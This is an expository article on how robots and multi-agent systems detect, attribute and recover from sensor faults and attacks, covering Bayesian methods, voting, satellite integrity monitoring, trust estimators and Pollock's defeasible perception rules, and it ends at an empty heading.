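With no faults, the lowest-score method made the robot fail in 4.2 per cent of trials that it would otherwise have completed, presumably because it removed a healthy sensor. By these figures, if at most one sensor is ever stuck, using this method all the time reduces failures only when a sensor is stuck in more than about 27 per cent of crossings. The threshold method caused no failures in healthy robots, but its results are sensitive to the threshold, according to the preprint. With five stuck sensors, both methods did far worse than perfect detection, which ignored only the faulty sensors.

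## Deciding which sensor is at fault

An alarm can correctly signal a fault without identifying which channel caused it. If the system then picks the wrong channel, it discards good readings and keeps the bad ones, which can be worse than having no alarm.

### Sharing out the blame

Suppose the doorway robot also has a sonar, as reliable as the camera and with the same 0.05 probability of being broken. The camera reports "clear" and the sonar reports "blocked". The two readings cancel out, and each sensor's probability of being broken rises from 0.05 to about 0.12. The most likely explanation, at 77 per cent, is that both sensors work and one of them made an ordinary error. The disagreement doesn't help identify which sensor is at fault. If the sonar had started with a fault probability of 0.01, the camera would end up five times as likely to be broken as the sonar, the same ratio as before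 the readings.

Sensors can also disagree because the robot's model of the world is wrong, even when both are working. A camera sees through a closed glass door, while a sonar pulse bounces off it. The mistake is the assumption that anything blocking a doorway is visible.

Philosophers know this difficulty as the Quine-Duhem problem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that something in the package is false without showing what. Michael Strevens proposed a Bayesian treatment in 2001. Let $h$ be the hypothesis and $a$ the auxiliary assumption. If the evidence does nothing except rule out their both being true, then

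$$P_{\text{new}}(h)=P(h)\,\frac{1-P(a\mid h)}{1-P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}.$$

In the doorway example, suppose there is no ordinary sensor noise and the camera is certain to be working. The robot assigns probability 0.99 to there being no glass door ahead ($h$) and 0.95 to its sonar working ($a$). The camera sees a clear doorway, but the sonar reports "blocked". Confidence in $h$ then falls to 0.83, and confidence in the sonar falls to 0.16. In an office where one doorway in five has a glass door, confidence in $h$ would start at 0.8 and fall to 0.17, while confidence in the sonar would fall only to 0.79. The assumption that was less certain beforehand loses more confidence.

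Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's idealisation oversimplifies the problem, and the doorway example shows why it might. At a glass door, a working sonar reports "blocked" every time, but a broken one does so only half the time. When the calculation includes this difference, confidence in the sonar in the first building falls to 0.28 instead of 0.16. A robot with complete sensor models can do the full calculation, so it doesn't need the shortcut. But its list of possibilities must include glass, or it will blame the sonar at every glass door.

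### Outvoting a sensor

If we add a lidar with the same error rate and fault probability, and it reports "clear", the probability that the doorway is clear rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The sonar's probability of being broken rises from 0.12 to 0.19, and the camera's falls back to 0.05. A third sensor can therefore break a tie when two sensors conflict. But the sonar is still 81 per cent likely to be working, so the lidar's reading is much stronger evidence about the doorway than about whether the sonar is broken.

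The vote also doesn't solve the glass door problem. Laser light can pass through glass, so the lidar may give the same wrong reading as the camera, and the robot will then reject the only correct one.

Keith Marzullo published a method in 1990 for combining readings from sensors that measure the same quantity. Each sensor supplies an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most $f$ of the $n$ sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least $n-f$ of the intervals. The method returns the shortest interval that covers every point meeting this condition.

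Suppose three rangefinders, at most one of them faulty, place a wall at 9.6–10.4, 10.0–10.8 and 11.5–12.3 metres. Only the stretch from 10.0 to 10.4 metres lies in two intervals, so that is the estimate. The third rangefinder must be faulty, because its interval overlaps neither of the others.

The readings do not always show which sensor is faulty. If the intervals are 9.6–10.4, 10.2–11.0 and 10.8–11.6, two separate stretches lie in two intervals each, and the method returns everything from 10.2 to 11.0, which still gives the robot a usable distance. The two outer intervals do not overlap, so they cannot both be right. The middle rangefinder is therefore sound and one of the others is faulty, but the readings do not determine which.

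The method needs no fault probabilities, which is an advantage when the faults might be attacks, but it does depend on $f$ being right. A faulty sensor can also widen the result by giving a very wide interval. If two working rangefinders give 9.6–10.4 and 10.2–11.0 and a faulty one gives 0–20, the result is 9.6–11.0, which is wider than either working sensor's interval. Marzullo proved that when fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the result is never wider than the widest interval from a working sensor. If half or more are faulty, there is no limit on how wide the result can get.

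### Five satellites to detect, six to exclude

Satellite navigation receivers apply the same kind of reasoning to equations instead of intervals, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver has four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and the error of its own clock. Each satellite provides one equation, so four satellites determine the position. But four equations in four unknowns can be solved exactly even when one of them is wrong, and the receiver has no spare equation to check the result against.

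A fifth satellite lets the receiver check for a faulty signal. If one signal is faulty, no single position fits all five, and the receiver raises an alarm. It cannot identify which satellite to drop, because any four of the signals fit some position perfectly.

With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and test the other five. Only the group without the faulty satellite is consistent, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and keep navigating. In practice the signals are noisy, the satellites have to be well spread across the sky, and the reasoning holds only for a single fault. An attacker who imitates every satellite at once can send signals that agree on a false position, and these signals pass the test for the same reason the coordinated errors in the power grid did.

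### Why recovery requires twice the redundancy

In 2014, Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi generalized these counts to systems that change over time. In their model, the state follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$ and the readings are $y_t=Cx_t+e_t$, where the error $e_t$ is zero for unattacked sensors and can take any value for attacked ones. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, at most $q$ of them, and which sensors these are is unknown. A set of sensors makes the state observable if their readings over time determine it completely. They showed that the system can recover the state, whatever the attacker does, if and only if the state stays observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed.

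The factor of two arises because an attacker who controls $q$ sensors can hide a difference between two states that affects as many as $2q$ sensors. Suppose that removing some $2q$ sensors leaves two different states, $x$ and $x'$, that the remaining sensors cannot distinguish. Divide the removed sensors into two groups of $q$, A and B. If the true state is $x$, an attacker who controls A can make it report what it would report under $x'$. If the true state is $x'$, an attacker who controls B can make it report what it would report under $x$. In both cases A's readings match $x'$, B's match $x$, and the remaining sensors' readings are the same, so no method can tell which state is the true one.

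The argument also works in reverse. Under any explanation of the readings, at most $q$ sensors are attacked, so two explanations together involve at most $2q$ attacked sensors. The remaining sensors are sound under both, so if they determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Detection needs half as much redundancy as recovery. As in the power grid, a false state goes undetected only if it fits every sensor outside the attacker's control, so it is enough for the state to stay observable after any $q$ sensors are removed. This explains the satellite numbers, since fixing a position requires four satellites, detecting one fault requires five, and recovering from it requires six. With a single unknown, such as the distance to a wall, detecting one faulty sensor requires two sensors and recovering from it requires three.

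Whether a system can identify a faulty sensor depends on what the remaining sensors can determine, not just on how many there are. For example, a cart on a rail might have three speed sensors and two position sensors, with an attacker possibly controlling one of the five. If the two position readings always differ by one metre, all three speed sensors are consistent with both, so the five sensors cannot establish where the cart is. Three position sensors alone would be enough, since successive positions also reveal the speed.

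The theorem does not account for noise, which limits how precisely a real system can recover its state. The search can also take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and up to five attacked, there are 15,504 groups of five to consider. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proposed a faster method based on convex optimisation.

### Sensors that fail together

All these results assume a limit on the number of faulty sensors, but one cause can disable several at once. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together on about three flights in a million. If 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, then all three fail on 50 flights in a million from that cause alone.

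On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 left Perpignan, in southern France, as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. The flight was a check of the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Information Sheet I*, an early notice from the BEA, the French air accident investigators. The A320 has three sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The flight computers use this angle to keep the aircraft from stalling.

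Three days earlier, maintenance staff had rinsed the aircraft without protecting these sensors, as FlightGlobal reported from the investigation. Water got into "at least two of the three sensors" and later froze, according to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report, BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010). James Albright, who writes accident studies for pilots, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stuck between 15:04 and 15:06, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and that the crew did not notice.

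About forty minutes later, the pilots slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the protection against high angles of attack. The aircraft stalled, and they lost control. The BEA paper *Hands across the sea* (2011) records that all seven people on board died.

The phrase "at least two" leaves open whether sensor 3 was working, although people often describe this as a case of two frozen sensors outvoting a correct third. The two frozen readings would have decided a vote either way, because the median of 4.2, 3.8 and any other number lies between 3.8 and 4.2. If the true angle had been 15 degrees and sensor 3 had reported it correctly, a computer taking the median would have used 4.2, and one that discarded the odd reading would have discarded the 15.

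A different kind of measurement, such as airspeed, could have exposed the fault. In level flight, an aircraft needs a larger angle of attack as it slows down, so if two sensors both stay near 4 degrees while the speed drops, their readings are inconsistent with the airspeed even though they match. Adding more sensors of the same design would have offered less protection, because the same hose could have wetted them all. Voting also requires each reading to be labeled correctly, and the labeling apparently failed on Qantas flight 72 in the same year.

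### Framing an honest sensor

An attacker can exploit the voting rule to make the system discard an honest reading. Suppose two honest rangefinders read 10.0 and 10.5 metres, and the system drops whichever reading is farthest from the median. An attacker who controls a third rangefinder and can see the honest readings reports 9.6 metres. The median is then 10.0, and 10.5 is farther from it than 9.6 is, so the system drops the 10.5. The two remaining readings average 9.8 metres, whereas the honest pair would have averaged 10.25.

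Permanent exclusion would do more damage, because it would leave the system with two rangefinders, one of them controlled by the attacker. If those two disagreed, there would be no majority to show which was wrong. A rule that removes sensors on slight evidence therefore lets an attacker remove uncompromised sensors without risking the one he controls.

### Trust among robots that share what they see

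The problem is harder when separate robots or vehicles share what they perceive. Each agent's reports are a channel, and an attacker who takes over one agent can choose which of its reports to falsify. Three papers from 2026 use quite different evidence to estimate how far to trust each agent.

*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao, 2026) uses knowledge of which agents could have been attacked to decide which to trust. Four agents search for a moving target, which can hack any vulnerable agent that comes too close. A Bayesian attack graph gives the probability that an outside attack succeeds against each agent and the probability that a compromise spreads from one agent to another. The system combines the graph with data from security monitors to calculate the probability of each of the 16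 possible combinations of compromised and healthy agents. It then rounds each agent's result to a trust value of 0 or 1, and agents with trust 0 have no influence on the estimate of the target's position.

The agents found the target in all 250 simulated runs. The median time was 39 seconds when an agent immune to attack found it first and 52 seconds when a vulnerable one did. In a comparison system without the attack graph, confidence stayed high while the position error was large, so the agents chased a target that was not there.

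The simulation makes fault easy to assign. Its monitors can miss an attack but never give a false alarm, and two of the four agents cannot be attacked at all. The false data also added about 15 metres to the measured range of a sensor with a range of only 10 metres, so a simple plausibility check would have caught it. The study still illustrates Strevens's point about prior probabilities. If the designers know which agents are vulnerable, the system can assign fault without waiting for a vote.

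Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, start with no such knowledge. Their system, NeST-Bayes, takes in only the robots' positions, their fields of view and the objects they report. It records where two robots report the same object and where one reports an object that another should see but doesn't. A neural network turns this pattern of agreement and contradiction into a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each robot and each object. Every robot and object has two running totals, $\alpha$ for favourable evidence and $\beta$ for unfavourable, which both start at 1. At each step the system adds $s$ to $\alpha$ and $1-s$ to $\beta$, and trust is

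$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Trust starts at 0.5, and each new score changes it less as evidence builds up. After 100 steps, the system keeps the robots and objects whose trust is at least 0.5.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on simulated teams of 5 to 20 robots and tested it on 100 new scenarios per setting. They compared it with trusting every robot, with a simple method that counts the same agreements and contradictions by fixed rules, and with MATE, an earlier estimator that also scores both agents and objects and shares a co-author, Miroslav Pajic, with NeST-Bayes. Against attackers who lied aggressively, 98.8 per cent of the robots that NeST-Bayes kept were honest, and it kept 93.8 per cent of the honest robots. When 40 to 50 per cent of the robots were hostile, those figures were 89.1 and 85.9 per cent, compared with 73.8 and 49.3 per cent for the simple method. In a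 more realistic simulated warehouse, with two attackers among five robots and shelves blocking many views, NeST-Bayes reached 92.5 and 92.0 per cent without retraining.

Cautious attackers were much harder to identify. They mostly invented objects that other robots already seemed to report, which is possible when several attackers report the same false object, and hid real objects that no other robot had confirmed. Against them, 86.5 per cent of the robots NeST-Bayes kept were honest, compared with 85.1 per cent when every robot was trusted and a slightly better 88.8 per cent with the simple counting method. Yet 97.0 per cent of the objects NeST-Bayes kept were real, compared with 88.3 per cent when every robot was trusted. It could still separate true reports from false ones when it could hardly identify the attackers, and a system that only scored each robot would have missed most of that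 benefit.

### An agent that lies about one object

Suppose a hacked car reports 20 objects in every frame, of which 19 are real and one is invented. A system starts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1, then adds 1 to $\alpha$ for each report that other cars confirm and 1 to $\beta$ for each one they contradict. After ten frames, $\alpha$ is 191 and $\beta$ is 11, so the car's trust is 0.95. It is still 0.95 after a hundred frames, because the ratio of honest to false reports stays the same. A separate score for this car's reports about the invented object would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.08 within ten frames.

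*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect evidence dilution and introduces a trust estimator, SABER, to prevent it. SABER keeps MATE's broad score for each vehicle. It also runs a cumulative sum test on each vehicle-object pair to detect vehicles that repeatedly omit an object in view or report one that no other vehicle supports. Only pairs that fail this test get their own trust score.

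SABER compares each suspicious report with $q$, the probability that the object exists according to the other vehicles, and weights the evidence in proportion to $|2q-1|$. If the others are evenly divided, $q$ is 0.5 and the report gets no weight. If $q$ is 0.9 and the vehicle omits the object, the omission counts heavily against it. SABER also uses contradictions saved during the cumulative test, so trust can fall as soon as a pairing comes under suspicion. The vehicle's overall trust cannot exceed its lowest score for any object under assessment, however accurate its other reports are.

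The tests used OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, with three to five agents in each scene. In 688 cases, ten normal frames came before a ten-frame attack. The table gives results for attacks on one object. Each cell shows the percentage of attackers flagged, then the percentage of honest vehicles wrongly flagged. LUCIA and ROBOSAC, two other defences, apply only when vehicles share the internal features of their neural networks instead of finished lists of objects.

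| Attack | MATE | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object, shared lists | 97.2 / 14.5 | – | – | 90.3 / 3.5 |
| Invent an object, shared lists | 11.4 / 10.1 | – | – | 100 / 5.6 |
| Hide an object, shared features (data fabrication) | 94.7 / 26.0 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 85.9 / 1.3 |
| Hide an object, shared features (SOMBRA) | 97.1 / 26.7 | 90.9 / 3.3 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 85.9 / 1.6 |
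| Invent an object, shared features (data fabrication) | 34.3 / 20.7 | 27.1 / 27.4 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 87.6 / 1.4 |

MATE flags more of the attackers who hide objects, but when vehicles share features it also flags about a quarter of the honest ones, or roughly one per scene with four honest vehicles. It is almost useless against invented objects in shared lists, partly because the attacker's own reports raise MATE's estimate that the object exists. ROBOSAC checks whether a vehicle's whole set of detections is consistent, so one false object rarely changes the result. LUCIA does well against SOMBRA, which disturbs the entire feature map, but poorly against attacks confined to one spot.

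Making MATE stricter does not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled MATE's penalty for contradictions, it flagged 36 per cent of the vehicles that added a false object to a shared list, but also 32 per cent of the honest vehicles.

Pooling is only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues had SABER keep one score for all of a vehicle's suspicious reports, it still caught 75 per cent of the attackers who invented objects in shared lists. When they let each vehicle's own reports count towards $q$, it caught none. These comparisons used the same flagging threshold for every version, which exaggerates the differences. Even with a threshold chosen for each version, the full system raised fewer false alarms when catching 90 per cent of attackers. Judging a vehicle only by the reports of others seems to matter at least as much as judging each object separately.

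The test conditions also suited a vote. Each scene had one attacker, and at least two honest vehicles could see every false object, giving the majority needed to recover from one attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with only one honest observer, SABER may be unable to tell which vehicle is the attacker. Two colluding attackers could presumably get the honest vehicle flagged, since one sufficiently low score is enough to flag a vehicle.

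So a single score per agent is a poor fit for an attacker who lies about one object, but separate scores let an attacker abandon each false object before the evidence against it builds up. SABER flagged only 1.2 per cent of vehicles that added a false object to a shared list for five frames, compared with all of them after ten. By the fifth frame, its scores already ranked most attackers below honest vehicles but had not yet fallen to the fixed threshold. An attacker who invented a new object every five frames would spread his lies over many short histories. Only the vehicle's broad score would reflect them all, and his truthful reports would keep that score high.

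## How far to lower trust in a sensor, and when to restore it

A robot that has traced a fault to its camera still has to decide how to interpret the camera's next report. What it should believe depends on how the camera has failed as well as how likely the failure is, so lowering its trust in the camera is not enough.

### The same report from three faulty cameras

As before, after a "clear" report, the probability that the doorway is clear is 0.9 if the camera works, 0.5 if it answers at random, and about 0.47 if an attacker is making it hide every obstacle. If the robot knows that a software bug has swapped the camera's two outputs, the probability falls to 0.1, because the camera now reports "clear" mostly when the doorway is blocked.

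Usually the robot only suspects a fault. The table gives the probability that the doorway is clear when a fault is certain, and when the robot assigned a fault a probability of 0.6 before the report.

| Fault | "Clear", fault certain | "Clear", fault probability 0.6 | "Blocked", fault certain | "Blocked", fault probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
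| Swaps its reports | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Hides every obstacle | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.22 |

If a robot knows that its camera swaps two reports, it loses no information, because it can reverse each one. It loses the most when the probability of a swap is 0.5, because the reports then give it no evidence about which of the two is true.

The suspected attack makes a "clear" report much weaker evidence, but a "blocked" report still lowers the probability of a clear doorway to 0.22, close to the 0.1 that a working camera would give. A camera under this attack hardly ever reports "blocked", so that report also lowers the probability of the attack from 0.6 to 0.13.

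A single trust score for the camera can't represent this difference. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), which describes the trust estimator that SABER builds on, does distinguish a distrusted source from an untrusted one, which is neither trusted nor distrusted. On its scale from 0 to 1, the camera that swaps its reports would belong near 0 and the random one somewhere in the middle, but the camera that hides obstacles has no obvious place.

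### Three rules for partial trust

The figures for a suspected fault come from a Bayesian mixture, which averages the answers for each possible state $f$ of the sensor:

$$P(x\mid z)=\sum_f P(f\mid z)\,P(x\mid z,f).$$

For the random fault, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The weights have to be the fault probabilities after the reading $z$. At even odds, a "clear" report leaves the probability of a random fault at 0.6 but raises that of the attack to 0.74. A robot that kept using 0.6 for the attack would get 0.64 instead of the correct 0.58.

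The mixture requires a sensor model for each fault, and designers may have no idea what a broken camera will do. Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, allows a system to leave part of its belief uncommitted. It divides one unit of belief, called mass, among sets of possibilities. Mass on the set "clear or blocked" represents ignorance, because it favours neither. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, use the theory to combine different kinds of medical scan. Their starting point is the standard discounting rule for a source of doubtful reliability:

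$${}^{\beta}m=\beta\,m+(1-\beta)\,m_?.$$

Here $m$ is the mass that the source's evidence supports, $\beta$ is the degree of belief that the source is reliable, and $m_?$ puts all the mass on ignorance. The system adopts $m$ if the source is reliable and $m_?$ if it is not, because an unreliable source provides no information.

Suppose a "clear" report from a reliable camera puts 0.9 on "clear" and 0.1 on "blocked". With $\beta=0.4$, discounting leaves 0.36 on "clear", 0.04 on "blocked" and 0.6 uncommitted. The robot's belief in "clear" is 0.36, and the plausibility of "clear", which also counts the uncommitted mass, is 0.96. These two values are more informative than a single probability, which would be 0.5 both when two good sensors contradict each other and when the only sensor is useless, even though only the useless sensor leaves all the mass uncommitted.

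But the robot needs a single probability to act on. Splitting the uncommitted mass evenly gives 0.66, the same as the mixture. Huang and colleagues instead divide each plausibility by the total, which gives 0.96/(0.96 + 0.64) = 0.6. A Bayesian would get the same result for a camera that always reports "clear" when broken, since it would report "clear" with probability 0.96 at a clear doorway and 0.64 at a blocked one. Their method therefore treats a broken sensor as if it were stuck at whatever it has just reported. This caution is sensible if nobody knows how the sensor fails, but it wastes information if the robot knows that broken cameras answer at random.

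Discounting can also account for reliability that depends on the true state. Huang and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who assigns 0.7 of his belief to a heart disease and 0.2 to a lung disease, leaving 0.1 uncommitted. He is fully reliable if the patient has the heart disease but only 60 per cent reliable if the patient has the lung disease. After contextual discounting, the plausibility of heart disease stays at 0.8, while that of lung disease rises from 0.3 to 0.58. His doubts about lung disease count for less because he might have had the same doubts about a patient who had it. In their system for scans, the reliability figures come from training data, with a separate figure for each type of scan and each kind of tissue.

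Contextual discounting applies naturally to the camera that hides obstacles, whose reliability is 1 if the doorway is clear and 0 if it is blocked. After a "clear" report, it puts the probability that the doorway is clear at 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, which agrees with Bayes' rule. After a "blocked" report, it gives 0.09 when the right answer is 1, because discounting can weaken what a report supports but cannot reverse it. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) mentions a broader approach that considers a source's relevance and truthfulness separately. In that approach, a camera that swaps its reports is relevant but untruthful, and one that reports at random is irrelevant.

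### Extra variance

For measurements such as distances, engineers often express lower trust as a larger variance. Independent estimates $x_i$ with variances $\sigma_i^2$ combine into

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{x})=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose rangefinder A measures the distance to a wall as 10 metres and rangefinder B measures it as 14. If both have a variance of 1, the fused estimate is 12 metres, with a variance of 0.5. If B's variance is really 9, the correctly weighted estimate is 10.4 metres, with a variance of 0.9. Using A alone gives a variance of 1, so B still helps slightly when it is weighted correctly. But if the robot keeps weighting the two equally, the true variance of its estimate is 2.5, and it would do better to exclude B.

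Extra variance does not correct a bias. Suppose that B's errors scatter as little as A's but its readings are consistently 4 metres too long, and the wall is really at 10 metres. Raising B's variance to 9 moves the estimate from 12 metres to 10.4, which is still 0.4 metres too long. Taking more readings makes the estimate look more precise without removing this error. After a hundred readings from each device, the calculated standard deviation of the average is under 10 centimetres, but the error is still about 40. This happens because the formula assumes that errors scatter around the true value and cancel out when averaged, which a bias does not do. Subtracting 4 metres from B's readings would correct the estimate and let B keep its full weight. If B is known to have a bias of unknown size, the robot can add the bias to its model as another unknown and estimate it by comparing B with A,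 as long as A is sound.

A fixed variance also works badly for absurd readings. If B, with its variance of 9, reported 1,000 metres, the fused estimate would be 109. A mixture with a fault variable would keep the estimate near 10, because a working rangefinder would practically never give such a reading, so B is almost certainly faulty.

### Pollock's rules for unreliable perception

Pollock built partial trust into OSCAR, a reasoning program that works with defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that later information can defeat. Three of its rules cover perception:

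- PERCEPTION: having a percept with content P at a given time is a defeasible reason to believe that P is true at that time.
- PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY: this reason is defeated if the agent is in circumstances R, and P is true with probability at most $s$ when the agent has such a percept in those circumstances. The figure $s$ must be lower than the reliability that PERCEPTION assumes.
- DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION: if $s$ is still above 0.5, the percept remains a defeasible reason to believe P, but a weaker one.

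The strength of a reason runs from 0 to 1. A reliability of $p$ corresponds to a strength of

$$r=2(p-0.5),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p=0.5(r+1).$$

A strength of 0.9 for PERCEPTION corresponds to an assumed reliability of 0.95. If an agent learns that PERCEPTION's reliability is only 0.7 in the present circumstances, the strength of its reason falls to 0.4. At a reliability of 0.5, the agent has no reason at all. In the program, Pollock gave PERCEPTION a strength of 0.98, which he says he chose arbitrarily.

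For one reading at the doorway, these rules work well with the Bayesian mixture. If the camera has a 0.6 probability of reporting at random, a "clear" report is right with probability 0.66, so it gives OSCAR a reason of strength 0.32. The rules for perception don't use a camera that swaps its reports, because its reliability is below 0.5. OSCAR can still use that camera through the statistical syllogism, a more general rule that supports a conclusion about a particular case from a known high probability. If the doorway is blocked after 90 per cent of that camera's "clear" reports, a "clear" report is a reason to believe the doorway is blocked.

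The difference appears when there is more evidence. Pollock's reliability is the probability that P is true given the percept, so it depends on how common P is. Suppose only one doorway in ten in a building is clear, and a working camera's "clear" reports are right half the time. Each report then has a strength of zero, as would a "clear" report from an equally good lidar. Yet if both sensors report "clear", Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A sensor model keeps the quality of the sensor separate from how common clear doorways are, whereas Pollock's reliability combines them into one number from which neither can be recovered.

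### Which circumstances count

PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY applies only when R is what Pollock calls projectible. In his example, wearing rose-coloured glasses gives you good reason to doubt that an object is red when it looks red, because it may well not be. Suppose instead that you aren't wearing the glasses but were born in the first second of the twentieth century. You then fit the description "born in that second or wearing rose-coloured glasses". Almost everyone who fits it is wearing the glasses, so people who fit it are poor judges of red. But that gives you no reason to doubt your own eyes.

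Pollock therefore bans "or" descriptions of this kind. He admits that nobody has a generally acceptable theory of which descriptions to allow, and that "projectible" is more a label for the problem than a solution to it. His program accepts simple statements, their negations, and combinations joined by "and", a rule he calls simplistic.

A Bayesian robot does not need the ban, because it conditions on everything it knows. Once it knows its camera's serial number and that the lens is not fogged, learning that the camera "has that serial number or a fogged lens" adds nothing. But the designers face a similar problem when they choose the initial fault probability of 0.05. They might base it on all cameras, cameras of the same model, or cameras of that model used in damp buildings. These groups may have different failure rates, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which group to use.

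When several facts lower the reliability of perception, Pollock's rules leave only the weakest inference undefeated. Suppose fog lowers a camera's reliability to 0.8 and a scratched lens lowers it to 0.7. If OSCAR has both facts, it uses 0.7, which may be too high. Suppose the camera is otherwise perfect, but fog replaces 40 per cent of its reports with random ones, which are right half the time, and the scratch independently does the same to 60 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the reports escape both, so the camera's reliability is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62. The inference's strength, which is 2 × (reliability − 0.5), should then be 0.24 rather than 0.4.

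OSCAR can use the lower figure if it has learned how the camera performs with fog and a scratch together. Pollock also notes that two problems can cancel out, as a blue tint in the lens might cancel yellow lighting. The agent can then use the statistical syllogism to adopt the higher reliability it has under both conditions together. His rule is a fallback for an agent that knows the effect of each condition but not of the combination. The rule is practical because it needs no model of how faults interact, but a robot that can build even a rough model should usually do better.

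### How long a fault lasts

An agent also has to know that R held when it had the percept. Typically, it knows only that R held earlier. Pollock's answer is a default presumption that things stay as they are, which weakens with time. After $\Delta t$ steps, its strength is

$$(2\rho-1)^{\Delta t},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a condition lasts for one more step. With his arbitrary setting of 0.999, the presumption has a strength of 0.82 after 100 steps and 0.14 after 1,000. An agent that has learned a different rate for a particular condition uses that instead. For sensor faults it will often need to, since fog lifts but a cracked lens does not mend itself.

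How long a fault is assumed to last can change what a sensor reading means. Russell and Norvig's *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* illustrates this with three models of a battery meter that suddenly reads 0. The Gaussian model allows only small errors. The transient-failure model adds a 0.03 probability that the meter reads 0 when the battery is full. The persistent-failure model also gives the meter a 0.001 probability of breaking at each step, after which it always reads 0.

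To illustrate the three models, suppose a full battery has a 1 in 100,000 chance of emptying in one step and, under the Gaussian model, a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a reading of 0. The probabilities are then roughly as follows.

| Zeros in a row | Empty (Gaussian) | Empty (transient) | Empty (persistent) | Meter broken (persistent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3% |
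| 2 | over 99.9% | 1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1% | 99% |

Under the transient model, each further zero requires another coincidence with a 3-in-100 chance, so by the fifth zero an empty battery is a much better explanation, but under the persistent model a single breakage explains all the zeros.

After the third zero, more zeros hardly change the relative probability of an empty battery and a broken meter, since either would produce them. A broken meter stays about a hundred times as likely because the designers made a breakage a hundred times as likely as a sudden discharge. If those figures are wrong, more readings from the meter will not correct them. *Exercise 15.19*, which uses the same model, is about what should happen if the zeros continue for ever. The robot should remain almost certain that the meter is broken, but the battery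 also drains in the meantime, so the robot should eventually believe that the battery is empty too.

If the meter returns to 5 after two zeros, the probability that it is broken falls from about one half to zero, because in the model a broken meter can never read 5. But a meter with a loose wire might read 0 for two steps, recover for fifty and then fail again. The model would reset the probability to zero at each recovery and treat each failure as unrelated to the last. To represent a loose wire, the fault variable needs another state, in which the meter works most of the time but fails far more often than a healthy one.

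### Evidence for readmitting a sensor

Suppose the robot assigns a 99 per cent probability to its doorway camera answering at random, and must decide whether to trust it again after an attempted repair. It can compare the camera with a lidar that is known to work and errs as often as a working camera. A working camera would agree with the lidar 82 per cent of the time and a random one half the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the camera works by 1.64. It takes 16 agreements in a row to bring the fault probability back below its original 0.05, and one disagreement cancels about two agreements.

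To collect this evidence, the robot has to keep reading the camera while giving its reports no weight. If the robot switches the camera off, it gets no new readings that could justify trusting the camera again.

Many systems use counters instead of calculating probabilities. *Online Diagnosis and Recovery* (Serafini, Bondavalli and Suri, 2007) studies networks of computers in cars and aircraft, which also need a rule for when to exclude a faulty member. It distinguishes transient faults, which have an outside cause and should not lead to exclusion, from intermittent faults, which come from inside the component, tend to recur and may become permanent. A single glitch looks the same in either case, so the system has to wait to see whether it recurs.

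In their scheme, each error raises a component's penalty counter, severe errors raise it more, and the system isolates the component when the counter passes a threshold. A reward counter records good behaviour, and the system readmits the component after a long enough run of it. Suppose each bad reading adds 1 to a sensor's penalty score, each good one subtracts 0.05 (never below zero), and the system excludes the sensor when its score reaches 3. A sensor that fails once every 50 readings never scores above 1. One that fails every fifth reading is excluded at its fourth failure, and a dead one is excluded after three readings.

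Bondavalli and Grandoni (1998) found in *A new heuristic to discriminate between transient and intermittent faults* that using two thresholds instead of one improved such a counter's performance and made it easier to tune. In the two-threshold version that Serafini and colleagues describe, a component whose count passes the first threshold is removed only temporarily and may return.

The timing of the checks matters as much as the thresholds. A system that checks too often counts one brief disturbance several times and may isolate a healthy component, while one that checks too rarely may let several faults occur before it responds. With suitable settings, Serafini and colleagues could almost rule out isolating components for transient faults in their two prototypes, and still isolate those whose hidden faults appeared only once every ten hours on average. They also cite earlier work which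 found that neither treating every fault as permanent nor treating every fault as transient gives the best reliability.

### Readmission after 1.2 seconds

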